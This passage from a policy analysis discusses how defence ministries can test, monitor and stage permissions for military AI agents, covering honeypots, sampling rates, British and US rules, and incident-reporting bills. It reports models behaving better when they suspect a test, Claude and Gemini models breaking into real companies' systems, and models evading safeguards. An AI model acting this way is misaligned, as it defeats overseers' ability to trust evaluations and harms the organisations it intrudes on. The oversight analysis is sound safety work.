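The 3/*n* rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If it behaves better when its inputs look like a test, running more tests only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

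In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix wrote that newer models were increasingly aware of being evaluated, citing Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 among other evidence.

Some models, though not necessarily all, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Nine models, for example, changed their priorities in war when researchers mentioned an alignment test. If a model suspects a test, a ministry therefore can't assume that its good results will hold in service.

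It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, some Claude models broke into real companies' systems after their testers had wrongly told them they were in a simulation. A military agent that took a real operation for an exercise might be just as careless. Testers should check that a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching and still takes care when it thinks nothing is real.

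More realistic tests help with the first problem. Pistillo and Stix suggest "honeypots", tester-controlled situations in real operations that give a model the chance to misbehave. They admit that honeypots are hard to build and need constant updating. The supply command could give its agent a genuine day's orders on the real system but hold back the orders it places. The agent would then have fewer clues that it was being tested.

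Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds rare failures slowly. If one in 100,000 of the supply command's actions is a serious failure, clerks who check 1% of a million daily actions would need about ten days to find one. They would notice a sudden change much sooner, because if an update raised the failure rate to one in 1,000, the same sample would contain about ten failures on the first day. The command could also put a few deliberately bad orders into the sample to check that the clerks, or the software that helps them, still catch mistakes.

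### The British system

Britain's directive on military AI, JSP 936, already bases the evidence a system needs on its risk. The American framework is not due to do this until 2027. According to CSIS, the directive gives each AI system one of five risk levels and requires staff to define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. Testers then examine the system under those conditions, at their limits, and with inputs that fall outside them. They might test the depot agent on an ordinary week, a week when orders triple, and a request for helicopter parts that aren't in its catalogue.

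The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence, turns these requirements into standard documents, including a model card that describes each system, a risk assessment and questions for reviewers. The documents make it harder to forget a question, but they don't set a standard for the answers. CSIS wants the centre to publish the minimum evidence for each risk level, so that suppliers know before they bid what they will have to show.

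The ministry's AI Model Arena tests models on realistic missions, with varied inputs and simulated attacks, instead of relying on fixed public benchmarks. This should give buyers better evidence than a supplier's own scores, and it makes it harder to train a model on the exact test.

The Arena is still a pilot, however, with no permanent funding and no published plan that suppliers could prepare for. CSIS also says the Arena needs secure facilities for testing at the right classification levels. The ministry has also not decided how to use the Arena's results in monitoring. If a model answered 97% of logistics questions correctly in the Arena, staff should be able to compare its performance in service with that figure and retest the model if its performance falls too far below it.

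CSIS wants contracts to specify the events that would make the ministry consider retraining a model, such as declining performance, incident reports or a change in the operating environment. A named official would make each retraining decision.

The European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that a full review of every update would take too long. The shorter approval process that CSIS proposes for retrained models makes sense for checking accuracy but is riskier for alignment. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data, even if its task stays the same. The short process should therefore include a fixed set of test questions about honesty and unlawful orders, which software could run overnight.

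### Reporting failures to the Pentagon

Testers have a better idea of what to look for if they know how similar models have failed. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require large AI contractors to share that information with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

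These companies would have to describe their security measures, list who can reach their models' weights and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

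The two sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Banks, a Republican, wants to stop insiders and foreign adversaries from stealing American technology. Gillibrand, a Democrat, says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The same reports would serve both purposes, which may improve the bill's chances of passing.

Some details could weaken the rules. The seven-day deadline starts only when a company decides that a problem is "material", so a company that doubted this could take much longer. Whether a deal meets the $100 million threshold also depends on how officials measure it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would qualify if officials counted its $200 million ceiling, but not if they counted the money the Pentagon had committed by March 2026. A startup with a small contract could fall outside the rules under either measure, even if its model were used for important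 work.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google confirmed this publicly only months later. If the bill had been in force and had covered Google's contracts, the Pentagon would have learned of the break-ins within seven days of Google judging them material. It could then have checked whether its own copies of Gemini had similar permissions.

A developer may never learn that its model has failed on an isolated network, so the department's own staff have to report those cases. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a central programme for such reports. Its definition of an incident includes near misses, in which a system could foreseeably have caused significant harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give testers more to learn from. After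 the most serious incidents, officials would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before the system could continue in operational use.

The programme would also protect people, including contractors, who report problems in good faith. This addresses the fear that a supplier that admits a fault will lose business. But the protection covers only punishment based on "that report alone", so the Pentagon could still cite another reason to drop a supplier that admitted a fault.

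### The 2027 defence authorisation act

The incident programme's chances depend on the authorisation act for 2027. The full House committee kept it in its bill, along with a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate's version proposed a similar repository for failures and near misses, and went further on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that it would have put several requirements into law:

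- Operators must be able to supervise a system, step in and stop it.
- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The operational test office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must never use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the test office's budget by two thirds, which might have left the office with too few people to do the extra testing that the law would have required.

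The Senate committee reported its version of the bill on 16 June. A vote to begin debate on that version failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. Negotiators from both chambers then worked out a joint text, which the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. At that point, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

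The joint text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has several sections on testing in general, including ones on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, a register of test sites and regional test centres, and an alternative testing route for certain programmes. In the part of the bill on research and testing, only one section heading mentions AI. That section covers a trial of automated tools for protecting AI systems' data.

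The House approved its incident programme in a separate part of the bill, on cyberspace. That programme and the weapons rules that the Senate committee approved may not become law, because negotiators can rewrite or drop any provision that the two chambers have not agreed on.

### Widening permissions as evidence accumulates

If the supply command waited for 300,000 clean tests before using its agent at all, clerks would go without a useful tool for months. The command can avoid much of this delay by letting the agent do more as the evidence grows. Each stage of use then produces some of the evidence for the next.

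| What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|
| Read stock records and answer questions | 3,000 checked answers with no serious error |
| Draft orders for a clerk to approve | 30,000 checked drafts with no serious error |
| Place orders under $500 that a clerk can cancel within a day | 300,000 orders with no serious error, confirmed by what the depots received |
| Place larger orders and reroute ordinary supplies | None, because any action that could kill someone still needs a person's approval |

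At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent could begin drafting orders after three days and placing small ones after about five weeks. The third stage would take most of a year, or a month if ten similar commands used the same system and pooled their results. Clerks would have a useful tool from the first week. This answers much of the argument for speed, since the hardest tests delay only the most dangerous permissions.

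Evidence from one stage doesn't carry over perfectly to the next. An agent that drafts orders well for a clerk to check may become careless or dishonest once it can place them itself. The command should therefore start each new stage at a single depot. It should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a permission, because after months of good results, staff will be reluctant to admit that the agent has got worse.

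Frequent updates cause a bigger problem, because a new model starts with no record of its own. If the command replaced its model every 30 days, no version would complete more than 30,000 tasks, and the command could never show that a model's failure rate was much below one in 10,000. Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release therefore conflicts with using them for any task that requires evidence of a lower failure rate.

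The command can keep using the proven model for orders while the new one answers questions. It could also have the new model process copies of the same orders without sending them, and compare the results. Staff would sometimes have to use an older model for the most dangerous work, but that drawback is acceptable unless the new model is known to be safer or the old one has a serious security flaw.

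Some jobs have no low-stakes version. Real missile attacks are too rare to provide thousands of practice cases, so testers have to rely on simulations, and people have to keep making the decision. An earlier bill by Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require formal approval for such uses. Before the Pentagon could use AI to support lethal targeting, for example, an official at under secretary level or above would have to confirm in writing that it had tested the system realistically, completed a legal review and planned for system failure. The Pentagon would tell Congress 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill has not advanced since its introduction in June, but its approval rule would fit well at the top of a system of staged permissions.

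### What testing costs

Browne and Bailey expect some AI systems to need thousands of simulated sorties, which would cost money and delay deployment. They consider the expense and delay worthwhile because a failure in combat could be far worse.

Judging the test results may take much longer than running the tests. If each of the 300,000 tests took half an hour and 1,000 copies of the agent ran at once, the tests would take a little over six days. If people then spent five minutes judging each result, they would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's working time. An AI judge that referred only 1% of the results to people would cut this to 250 hours, but testers would first have to find out how many failures the judge missed.

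Monitoring costs money for as long as the system is in use, and managers can easily cut it because nothing visibly breaks when they do. CSIS warns that without its own budget, monitoring slips "from obligation to goodwill", and wants contracts to fund monitoring, evaluation and retraining from the start. A command that can't afford to monitor an agent can still use it safely by keeping it at the drafting stage, where clerks check everything anyway.

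### Secrecy and independent checks

Commercial secrecy and classification may rule out independent checks. Developers protect their weights and training data because rivals would copy them. The Pentagon can't publish a list of a model's weaknesses without helping its enemies. Pistillo and Stix point out that military versions of models will probably never reach the public, so outside researchers can't look for faults in them as they do with commercial models.

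Some of the safety measures are secret. In August 2026, the White House was working on them privately with AI companies while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" approach, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Officials have good reasons to hide a safeguard's details from attackers, but if nobody outside the White House and the companies can examine the measures, Congress has to trust that they work.

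Secrecy is a much greater obstacle to public checks than to independent ones. An independent tester must have security clearance and no stake in the result, and could come from a national laboratory, another military service or a specialist company. CSIS proposes that the British ministry buy testing and monitoring directly from accredited companies that have no part in supplying the model. For most of the tests described here, the tester only needs to send the model requests and read its logs, so the developer could keep its training data private. Searching for a backdoor is an exception, because access to the weights and training data would help a great deal.

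In a letter to the Trump administration, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). The Pentagon could partly meet this call without revealing how to attack a model. For each broad type of use, it could publish who ran the tests, how many they ran, what limit they set in advance and whether the model met it. Congressional staff with security clearances could see the specific failures.
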